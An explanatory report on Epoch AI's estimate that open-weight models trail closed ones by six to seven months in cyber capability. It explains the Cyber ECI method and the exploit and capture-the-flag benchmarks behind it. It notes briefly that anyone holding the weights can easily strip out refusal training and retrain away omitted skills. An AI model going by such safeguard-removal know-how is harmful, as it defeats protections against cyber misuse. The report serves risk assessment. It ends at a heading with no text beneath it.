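# Epoch AI's finding that open-weight models are six to seven months behind on cyber

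## Open-weight models, closed models and what a lag in months means

On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in artificial intelligence, estimated that open-weight AI models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best score closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

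The score comes from the Cyber ECI, the cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch added 34 to build the Cyber ECI.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US developer Anthropic, reports that Zhipu AI uses the name Z.ai outside China. The company was founded in 2019 and has close ties to Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to *GLM-5.3*, an Interconnects newsletter post on the model's launch. Two government bodies also test AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency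 NIST, publishes assessments of individual models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but that it still fell well short of the strongest closed US models.

### Who controls the weights

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) lists the download at 1.56 terabytes.

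An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model only through services it controls, such as an app or an API (a connection for other software). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* makes the same distinction.

Not everyone can run an open-weight model on their own hardware. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German news report, gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for that model and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. But commercial hosts such as Fireworks and Baseten run open-weight models for customers who lack the machines, so hardware limits who can keep a private copy more than who can use the model. Open weights can also come with licence conditions. Willison writes that Moonshot began, with Kimi K2 in July 2025, to require its largest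 commercial users (those with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue) to display the model's name. Such a licence binds companies that worry about lawsuits, but it places no technical restriction on the file.

The difference that matters for security is in the safeguards against misuse. The developer of a closed model handles every request, so it can monitor what users ask, use classifiers to flag or block suspicious requests, ban accounts, decide who gets access, repair a safeguard after someone finds a way round it, and withdraw the model. In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview's ability to build attacks too dangerous for general release, and gave the model only to trusted defenders through a programme named Project Glasswing.

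An open-weight developer can apply the same measures to its own hosted service. Interconnects reports that Z.ai does this, screening requests with a classifier and monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. These measures don't apply to copies that other people run on their own computers. Those copies keep only the safeguards that the developer trained into the model, mainly refusals, and AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often undo refusal training easily.

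A developer can also act before release. Moonshot cut hacking data from the training of its later model Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Leaving a skill out seems harder to undo than training the model to refuse, but anyone with the weights can still train the model further on data they choose. This further training, called post-training, can change a model a great deal. Z.ai used it to turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, though with far more computing power than most people have. As a precaution, Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments and held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

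A developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. It can delete the files from Hugging Face, the site where most open-weight developers publish, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded and shared. This lack of control also makes open weights useful. A hospital or a bank can run the model without sending data to anyone, adapt it to a specific task, and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire. Safety researchers, including those at AISI, also need the weights for some of their work. A lag in months therefore roughly measures how long a capability is available only under a developer's controls before an open-weight model has it too.

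### Finding flaws, exploiting them and attacking a network

"Cyber" covers several skills, and models are better at some than others. Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw in software that someone could misuse. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the example of reading a program's code and spotting a line that could corrupt the computer's memory. Exploit development turns a known flaw into a working attack. In the same example, that means finding an input that corrupts the memory precisely enough to crash the program or make it run an outsider's code. An attacker needs both skills. A defender can do a lot with discovery alone, although a working exploit helps confirm that a suspected flaw is real and worth someone's time.

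A single lag for "cyber" averages over skills on which the same model can perform differently. According to Z.ai's own figures, which Axios reported, GLM-5.3 beat two leading closed models on a test of finding known flaws but trailed both on a test of exploiting them.

Testers also distinguish two formats. One is the narrow cyber task, a short, self-contained test of one skill. Many are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI grades its narrow tasks by who could typically solve them, from someone with a technical background but little security experience to an expert with ten or more years of experience.

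A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. A model may stall because it lacks a skill or because it loses track of the attack partway through, and AISI cannot always tell which. Nobody defends the simulated network, so success on a range is limited evidence that a model could attack a well-defended company.

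### Counting the months

The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date, and the closed frontier is the same thing with only closed models in the count. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching it. To compute it, take an open-weight model with score *s*, and let *C* be the first date on which any closed model scored *s* or more. If the weights came out on date *R*, then:

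- the lag at release is *R* − *C*;
- the lag on any later date *T*, while no better open-weight model has appeared, is *T* − *C*;
- the gap in points on date *T* is the best closed score on that date minus *s*.

On a chart with dates along the bottom and scores up the side, the first two are horizontal distances and the third is a vertical one.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, worked this through for general capability, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first publicly available closed model at that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days later, on 4 November 2026, so *C* is 1 September. On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days only because 29 days had passed since the weights came out.

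So the lag today grows by one day each day and drops only when a better open-weight model arrives. Both numbers are correct. Moonshot took 64 days to catch up with a particular closed model, and when Raschka looked, closed models had been at the level of the best open-weight model for 93 days. Published lags are comparable only if they are of the same kind, because the date of measurement alone can make a month's difference.

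The vertical gap, measured in points, widens as soon as the closed frontier leaps ahead. On 3 December the best closed model on Raschka's index, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which left K3.1 Pro 31 points behind. If Anthropic had never released Fable 5.2, the gap in points would have been smaller, but K3.1 Pro would still have been 93 days behind, because *C* depends only on when closed models first passed 337. A leap lengthens the lag in months only later, if open-weight developers need longer to match it. This matters for cyber, where Epoch put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend.

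Points and months do not convert at a fixed rate. Raschka's second example is Amazon Ergo, the leading US open-weight model, which scored 323. It was only 14 points below K3.1 Pro, but on 3 December it was 177 days behind the closed frontier, 84 days more than K3.1 Pro. Closed developers had taken only slightly longer to gain the 31 points above K3.1 Pro than the 14 points below it. Similarly, on the general ECI, Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points since January 2026, corresponding to four months, and likened it to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

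The closed frontier also rises in steps, one release at a time, so a small error in an open-weight model's score can produce a large error in its lag. If the model scores just below a closed model on the frontier, its matching date is that closed model's release date. If it scores just above, the matching date moves to the next release that raised the frontier, perhaps months later, and the lag shrinks by the same amount.

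Finally, the lag depends on which dates are used. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and he adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. According to Interconnects, this matters a good deal because Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. If so, the lag between release dates understates the gap between the laboratories, though it is still the right measure of what outsiders can access. Limited releases are harder to date. For an open-weight model that matched Mythos Preview, the lag would be measured from April 2026 if access for selected defenders counts as a release, and from a later date if it does not.

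An open-weight model can be dated by its announcement or by the release of its weights. Moonshot released the weights 11 days after announcing Kimi K3 and 12 days after announcing K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai took 14 days with GLM-5.3. Until the weights are out, the developer controls access to the model just as a closed developer would, so the weight release date is better for questions about misuse.

### When the models came out

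The release dates below cover the models that matter most for the cyber comparison, and all but two are firm. AISI places DeepSeek V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, five months after Claude Opus 4.5 and seven months after Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests late April 2026. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* puts the release of GLM-5.2 one day after the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models, which would make it 13 June. Interconnects gives 22 June, but a nine-day difference is small compared with a lag of several months.

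Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the model's weights by 4 November. Raschka dates their release to that day, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported it the next day. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also dates the model's release to October and the release of its weights to November.

| Model | Developer | Type | Release | Source for the date |
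|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 24 November 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Closed | 5 February 2026 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | Closed | 5 February 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Closed | 7 April 2026, to Project Glasswing participants only | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Closed | 23 April 2026 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Open-weight | About late April 2026 | AISI |
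| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Closed | 9 June 2026 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open-weight | June 2026 (13 or 22 June) | *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*; Interconnects |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Open-weight | Announced 16 July 2026; weights 27 July 2026 | Beijing Municipal Government; Willison |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open-weight | Announced 14 August 2026; weights 28 August 2026 | Axios; KIberblick |
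| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Open-weight | Announced 23 October 2026; weights 4 November 2026 | Moonshot AI; Raschka |

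## How Epoch calculates the Cyber ECI

To measure a lag in months, Epoch needs a score for every model on one common scale. No single test provides that, partly because developers and outside testers run different benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That was about a fifth of the 6,802 scores they would have had if every model had taken every test.

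The other reason is that benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. According to Epoch AI, this tends to happen within one to three years. The maximum is often below 100%, because even a perfect model would fail faulty questions. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 1,507 past software flaws, on which the best combinations of model and tools succeeded about 20% of the time. A year later, Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 4.6's score as 74% and judged that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated the test.

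Epoch gets round both problems by linking the tests through models that took more than one of them. In Epoch's general data, the small model Mistral 7B scored 54% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and GPT-5 scored 87% on the OTIS Mock AIME, a set of much harder competition problems. Neither has a score on the other's test. But GPT-4 took both, scoring 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the Mock AIME, which shows how much harder the second test is. With many such overlaps, Epoch can put all three models on one scale, with Mistral 7B at 112, GPT-4 at 126 and GPT-5 at 150.

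### The formula

The formula comes from item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) had already applied the theory to AI systems, treating them as the examinees and tasks such as games as the exam questions. Epoch instead uses a model's average score on a whole benchmark, because testers often don't publish results for each question.

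For any model and any benchmark, Epoch AI predicts the score as

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the benchmark's slope. (*C* has nothing to do here with the date *C* used above to count months.) Capability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the predicted score rises as capability passes that point. It reflects how varied the questions are: if they are all about equally hard, a model goes from failing most of them to passing most of them within a short stretch of the scale.

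Take two models with capabilities of 150 and 160, and three benchmarks with a slope of 0.15. All of these numbers are invented.

| Benchmark | Model at *C* = 150 | Model at *C* = 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, *D* = 120 | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| Well matched, *D* = 150 | 50% | about 82% |
| Hard, *D* = 180 | 1.1% | 4.7% |

The well-matched benchmark separates the two models clearly. On the easy one, the same ten-point gap in capability changes the score by less than one percentage point, which a few badly worded questions could hide. Suppose a grading mistake lowers the weaker model's score there from 98.9% to 97.9%. Solving the formula for capability then gives about 146 instead of 150. The same mistake on the well-matched benchmark would move the estimate by less than 0.3 points.

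Slopes differ a good deal between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two general benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark is therefore good for ranking models that are close in capability, but it saturates sooner.

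### From test scores to a cyber score

Epoch knows only the scores, so it estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, by searching for the values that give predicted scores closest to the actual ones.

For the general index, which according to Epoch AI's *Overview* draws on 41 benchmarks, Epoch now does this with a Bayesian model, which returns a range of plausible values for each quantity. For cyber it starts from its older method, least squares. This picks the values that make the following sum as small as possible:

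sum of (predicted score − real score)² + 0.1 × (sum of all squared *C*, *D* and *a*) / (*M* + 2*B* − 2)

Here *M* is the number of models and *B* is the number of benchmarks. The first part measures how far the predictions are from the actual scores. The second part, called a regularization term, is a small penalty on large values that Epoch includes to make the fitting more efficient. The penalty also prevents the estimated capability of a model that scored 100% on every benchmark from rising without limit, which would otherwise happen because the formula's predictions approach 100% but never reach it.

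Epoch first pools the general data with the scores from the 34 added cyber benchmarks and refits everything together. This gives each cyber benchmark a difficulty and a slope on the same scale as the general ones, and it allows a model's results in maths or programming to help estimate how hard a new cyber test is.

Epoch then holds the difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone. Scores in other subjects now affect the estimate only indirectly, through those difficulties and slopes. Suppose a model has only two cyber scores, 60% on a benchmark with difficulty 150 and 30% on one with difficulty 165, both with a slope of 0.15 (again invented). By itself, the first score implies a capability of about 153, and the second about 159. If we ignore the small penalty, the least-squares estimate from both scores is about 155, where the formula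 predicts 68% and 18%.

That compromise hides a real feature of the model, which did worse than predicted on the easier test and better on the harder one. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. They found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on a programming benchmark and fell short on one involving images. Still, predictions based on a single number explained on average 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The figure was 71% on those with more than 25 scores, and new cyber tests often have far fewer.

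The last step in calculating the score is to rescale it. The formula doesn't fix where zero lies or how large a point is. Its predictions stay the same if we add ten to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch therefore stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI set the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 20 points on the general, maths and cyber indices alike. The indices therefore would not show whether models had improved twice as fast at hacking as at maths during those 14 months, and Epoch warns against using them to compare long-run progress between subjects. They can show a single model jumping ahead in one subject, or one company's models doing better there than their general scores would suggest.

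This problem does not affect a lag measured in months, because rescaling moves every model on the cyber index in the same way and changes neither their order nor their release dates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* would give GLM-5.3 the same lag of six to seven months with any other pair of reference points.

### Where the intervals come from

Epoch publishes a 90% interval with each score, which it calculates by bootstrapping. A bootstrap sample is a data set drawn at random from the real one, with repeats allowed, so some results appear more than once and others drop out. If the estimate changes a lot from sample to sample, it depends heavily on a few results.

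The joint refit supplies 200 bootstrap versions of the benchmark difficulties and slopes. For each version, Epoch draws ten random samples of each model's cyber scores and re-estimates the model's capability from each sample, which gives 2,000 estimates per model. The interval covers the middle 90% of these estimates.

For the invented model with two scores, two random draws give the first test twice in a quarter of cases, the second test twice in another quarter, and one of each in the remaining half. The estimates are about 153, 159 and 155 respectively, so the interval runs from 153 to 159 before accounting for any doubt about the benchmarks themselves. Epoch requires at least two benchmarks for an index limited to one subject, and four for the general index. A model with a dozen cyber scores will usually have a much tighter interval than one with only two.

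Bootstrapping can show that a model's scores disagree, but it can't detect an error they all share. If a developer used an unusually good harness (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and repeated attempts) on every test, all the scores would be too high, but the interval could still be narrow.

### The cyber tests

The first version of the index, in June 2026, used about fifteen benchmarks. The current version adds 34 to the general data. The actual growth may be smaller, because Epoch AI listed AISI's capture-the-flag tasks as one item in June but entered their four difficulty levels as four separate benchmarks. The details below come from the June list, in which Epoch described each benchmark.

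Epoch scores AISI's narrow tasks by the average success rate of a single attempt, known as pass@1. Models rarely complete AISI's ranges in full, so Epoch scores those by the average share of steps completed. A model that averaged 16 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" would score 50%. Epoch used only runs with a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), except for one old model that had stopped improving long before it reached its smaller limit. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts, but the index excludes this result because AISI didn't report the average number of steps completed.

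CyberGym gives the model a program's code and a short description of a flaw that the developers have since fixed. The model must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The testers run the input on the program from before and after the fix, and count it only if the old version crashes and the fixed one does not. This rules out most crashes that have some other cause. A successful input shows that the flaw is real and reachable, but turning it into a working attack would take much more work.

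The June list had two newer tests for exploit development. One of them, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), uses 41 flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers. Lee and Brumley object to earlier tests that recorded only success or failure and often counted a crash as success, because a model that can only crash a browser would get the same mark as one that can take it over. ExploitBench divides the progress from a crash to a takeover into 16 capabilities, and a program checks each one with the browser's normal protections switched on. Epoch uses the average share of the 16 that a model reached, and gives full marks to any attempt that ended with the model running code of its own choice.

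*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model receives an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an attack that runs unauthorized code. To prove success, it must retrieve a secret text that is otherwise out of reach. A second AI system then reads the record of the attempt to check that the model used the intended flaw and not an easier one. Epoch uses the results from the setting with the standard protections switched off.

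The two tests also limit effort differently. ExploitGym gives a model two hours, while Lee and Brumley stop it after 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limit turns because a time limit puts models with slow servers at a disadvantage, and they point out that some models got through about eight times as many turns as others in ExploitGym. Part of the difference in ExploitGym scores between developers could therefore come from the speed of their service.

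CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, is closer to a cyber range. Its scenarios are built from real incidents and have several stages, simulated employees and monitoring tools that react to what the model does. Irregular keeps them private so that models can't see them in training. It concedes that a simulation can't fully reproduce a real company's defences and people. Only complete runs count. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% and Mythos Preview 29.2%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored zero. Epoch can learn from a zero that the test was too hard for a model, but it can learn very little about how far the model fell short.

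The rest of the June list was a mixture:

| Benchmark | Task | Score used | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks | Average success per attempt | Public leaderboard |
| CVE-Bench | Attacking web applications with known flaws | Average success per attempt | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks | Hardest of its levels | Success within 12 attempts | OpenAI |
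| OpenAI's cyber ranges | 15 simulated networks | Success within 16 attempts | OpenAI |
| SCONE-Bench | 405 programs on the Ethereum blockchain that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025 | Share exploited within 8 attempts | Anthropic |
| XBOW-Web | Private test of attacks on websites | Success rate | XBOW, a security company |
| CTI-REALM | Writing rules that detect attacks | Average reward between 0 and 1 | Mostly the benchmark's own paper |

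It also included two simple tests, InterCode-CTF and NL2Bash, with results from Lyptus Research. Mixing single-attempt scores with best-of-16 scores is not a problem in itself, as long as every model had the same number of attempts on a given test. More attempts make a test easier, and the fit accounts for this by assigning the test a lower difficulty.

### Capping scores at what is possible

The formula assumes that a sufficiently capable model would score 100%. On two of the tests that is impossible, and Epoch corrects for it.

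Many of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym can't be exploited to run unauthorized code, however good the attacker. The benchmark's developers told Epoch privately that they thought 60 to 70% could be with the protections off, so Epoch set a perfect score at 65%, or about 584 flaws. This correction raises Mythos Preview's score from 17% to 27% (157 successes) and GPT-5.5's from 13% to 21% (120 successes).

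Without a cap, the index would badly underestimate strong models. A flawless model would score only 65%, and with the invented slope of 0.15, the formula would place it only about four points above the test's difficulty. The choice of cap matters little while models are still far from the ceiling, and Epoch reports that any cap from 50% upwards gave similar results. It will matter more as scores rise, because a model with 550 successes would be close to the maximum under one estimate of the ceiling and well below it under another.

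Epoch caps CyberGym at 95% because it found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. Wang and colleagues had checked 300 of the cases themselves and found that their filter for adequate descriptions was 96% precise, which agrees well with Epoch's figure. Correcting for the cap raises Claude Opus 4.6's score from 74% to 78%.

Epoch suspects that even this cap is too high. CyberGym's instructions don't make it very clear that the model must use the flaw described and no other. Anthropic reported that leading models cause some crash in more than 95% of cases, so many of their remaining failures may be crashes from the wrong flaw. If so, the differences between top scores partly measure how models interpret an ambiguous instruction. The formula also magnifies these differences, because a percentage point adds the most to estimated capability near the ceiling. CyberGym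 can still estimate the capability of weaker models well, but it is a poor measure of the gaps between the best ones.

### Who supplies the scores

Epoch compiled the June scores from other organisations' publications. Some came from independent testers such as AISI or from public leaderboards, but many came from the developers' own system cards and release posts. For its general index, Epoch acknowledges that developers may choose results that flatter their models, and it runs its own tests to guard against this. The June cyber index included no such tests. Some values are also approximate because Epoch read them off published charts, and it could not confirm the details of XBOW's test with the company.

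Developers can also train with a benchmark in mind, which raises the score more than the underlying skill. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively than closed ones. If so, its indices would understate the gap between the two. Epoch was discussing general capability, but in cyber the problem would be greatest for tests with public questions and would hardly affect private ones like CyScenarioBench.

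Coverage is also uneven. OpenAI's internal exercises appear only in its own system cards, and AISI and Irregular choose which models to test. Two models on the Cyber ECI may therefore have few benchmarks in common, in which case their scores are comparable only through the benchmarks' estimated difficulties. Those estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest tests. Ho and colleagues thought it likely that their method overestimates the difficulty of these tests, because most models score near zero on them and the few good results carry little weight. This would inflate the scores of models that do well on them.

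All of these values can change because Epoch refits the whole index each time it adds models or tests. A model's score may shift a little even if nobody has retested it. Epoch runs a separate joint refit for the Cyber ECI, so it can fall behind updates to the general index.

### The first use of the index

Epoch built the Cyber ECI to settle an argument over whether Mythos Preview was a leap in cyber skills, as Anthropic had described it. Sceptics had replied that GPT-5.5 was about as good on many of the same tests, yet its release had led to no catastrophe.

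Epoch AI drew a straight line through the scores of leading models since early 2025 and measured how many months ahead of it the new models were. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, so at the earlier pace a model that strong would have arrived around November 2026 instead of April. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Both figures measure a model's lead over the trend line, not over other models.

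Even the low end of Mythos Preview's interval is a clear jump. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain from these numbers, because the two intervals overlap between three and five months. The unsaturated tests are better evidence of that lead. On ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley found that Mythos Preview could use 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code, while GPT-5.5 could do so with one.

Much of the disagreement came from the data people used. Some of the first comparisons used a version of Mythos Preview from partway through its development, which was close to GPT-5.5 but weaker than the April release. Others relied on tests that both models had nearly saturated, such as Cybench and CyberGym. Most of the jump on the index came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench, where earlier models had more room to improve.

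These benchmarks mainly test attacking. In June, Epoch judged that they mostly measured exploit development, and it knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. The closest was a private Anthropic test, in which models also earn credit for exploiting the flaws they find. Mythos 5 found a flaw and caused at least a crash in 80% of cases, compared with 76.7% for Mythos Preview and 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Only one benchmark on the June list, CTI-REALM, was explicitly about defence.

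This mix affects any lag that Epoch calculates from the index. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Such a model will look further behind on an index made mostly of exploit tests than on one made mostly of discovery tests.

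## What benchmark scores say about the lag

Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, who made the estimate for Epoch, looked at where the best open-weight model ranks among the closed ones. In October 2026 the best was GLM-5.3, with a Cyber ECI of 160 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*). It ranked just above OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at 157, and just below GPT-5.5, at 162. Claude Mythos Preview was next at 165. The best closed models of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171.

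If GPT-5.4 scores 50% on a cyber benchmark with the slope of 0.15 from the invented examples above, the index formula gives expected scores of about 61% for GLM-5.3, 77% for Mythos Preview and 89% for the two leaders. So GLM-5.3 is close to the closed models of the spring and clearly behind those of the autumn.

### Where the six to seven months come from

The months follow from release dates, which Epoch AI lists for both GPT models.

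| Closed model | Cyber ECI | Release | Months before GLM-5.3's weights (28 August) | Months before Epoch's estimate (16 October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 157 | 5 March 2026 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 165 | 7 April 2026 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 162 | 23 April 2026 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

On these scores, closed models had not quite reached GLM-5.3's level in early March and had passed it by early April. Counted back from 16 October, those two dates are 7.4 and 6.3 months away, which is very probably why Epoch gives a range. (GPT-5.5 came out after Mythos Preview with a lower score, so it never raised the frontier.)

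Other ways of reading the same scores give slightly different lags. Under the earlier definition, which uses the first closed model with an equal or better score, the lag is measured from Mythos Preview and is 6.3 months. A straight line from GPT-5.4 to Mythos Preview would reach 160 around 17 March, which gives 7.0 months. Counting only publicly available models moves the starting point to GPT-5.5 and gives 5.8 months.

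All of this assumes that the six to seven months count back from October. Barry writes that closed frontier models were at this level six to seven months "earlier", which could also mean before GLM-5.3's release. Z.ai announced the model and published its weights in August. Six to seven months before that is mid-January to late February, the time of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

The October reading is much more likely. Mantell and Stewart, writing on 23 October, say that closed models were at this level six to seven months "ago", and they say it right after listing the March and April models. The August reading would require a model from about February to have scored 160 or more, and GPT-5.4 would then have been an odd choice for comparison.

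CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 already had cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. Its successor, GLM-5.3, scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4%, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. GLM-5.3 should therefore be well ahead of Opus 4.6 in cyber.

The finding means different things depending on whether the lag is measured in October or August. If it is measured in mid-October, seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights became available to download, then a model first reached GLM-5.3's level of skill six to seven months before that date. Z.ai took less time to match that level, publishing the weights 4.7 months after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders and 4.2 months after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. If the lag is measured in August, it would have been six to seven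 months when GLM-5.3 was released and about eight months by October.

This level of skill therefore existed only behind a developer's safeguards for closer to four or five months than six or seven.

### How far the score could be off

Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the cyber scores come from only a few tests. How much an error in GLM-5.3's score would change the lag varies, because the closed frontier did not rise at a steady pace. It rose by eight points in the 33 days between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, then by only six more by October.

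If the true score were above 157 and no higher than 165, Mythos Preview would still be the first closed model to match it, and the lag would stay at 6.3 months. If the score were 157 or a little below, the matching date would move back to 5 March or earlier, and the lag would be at least 7.4 months. If it were above 165, the matching date would move forward to the release of the next closed model that beat Mythos Preview. If that was Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June and which did modestly better on cyber tests, the lag would drop to about 4.2 months.

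Errors of this size are plausible. On the general index, Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.71 with an interval from 158.95 to 164.88, about six points wide. An interval of that width around GLM-5.3's score would run from 157 to 163 and be consistent with a lag of six to seven months. A new model with few cyber results could easily have an interval of ten or twelve points, which would be consistent with a lag of anywhere from about four months to more than eight.

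The closed models' scores are uncertain too, though some of that uncertainty cancels out. If Epoch has overestimated the difficulty of a benchmark that GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview both took, both scores will be too high, and the lag may hardly change. Errors that affect only one model distort the lag more. For example, a weak result on a single test could make GPT-5.4's score too low to show that closed models had reached 160 by March.

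### The lag in general capability

Epoch AI had already measured the lag on its general index twice. In October 2025, it put the average at three months, or around seven points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. As of May 2026, the average since January was four months, or eight points.

That is weak evidence that the general lag was growing. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, gives a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points for the May estimate, which includes the earlier figure. Between the two estimates, Epoch also changed how it calculates the general index. Both figures are for the best open-weight models of any size, most of which need expensive hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier.

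The cyber lag of six to seven months looks two or three months longer than these averages, partly because it is the lag of one model on one day, while the averages cover several models. Some of the difference disappears if we treat the general scores in the same way as the cyber ones.

In the data that Epoch AI published with the May estimate, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, scored 148.2. GPT-5 had passed that score by 7 August 2025, so Kimi K2.5 was 5.7 months behind when it was released. Its successor, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6 on 20 April, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. By this measure, both models were slightly further behind in general capability than GLM-5.3 was in cyber when its weights came out. The scores' intervals are about ten points wide, so the ranking of these lags is weak evidence, but it shows how much the apparent difference depends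 on how the lag is counted.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber than it did overall. It judged the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in cyber to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. CAISI dates GLM-5.2's release to 16 June, so the model was about six months behind overall and a little over four months behind in cyber.

Raschka's figures give some support to a longer cyber lag. Raschka found that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July, which matches the time since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, so the comparable cyber figure for GLM-5.3 is the 127 days since GPT-5.5. That would make the cyber lag about a month longer, though the two figures come from different indices and cover models from different Chinese companies.

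### Why cyber might be further behind

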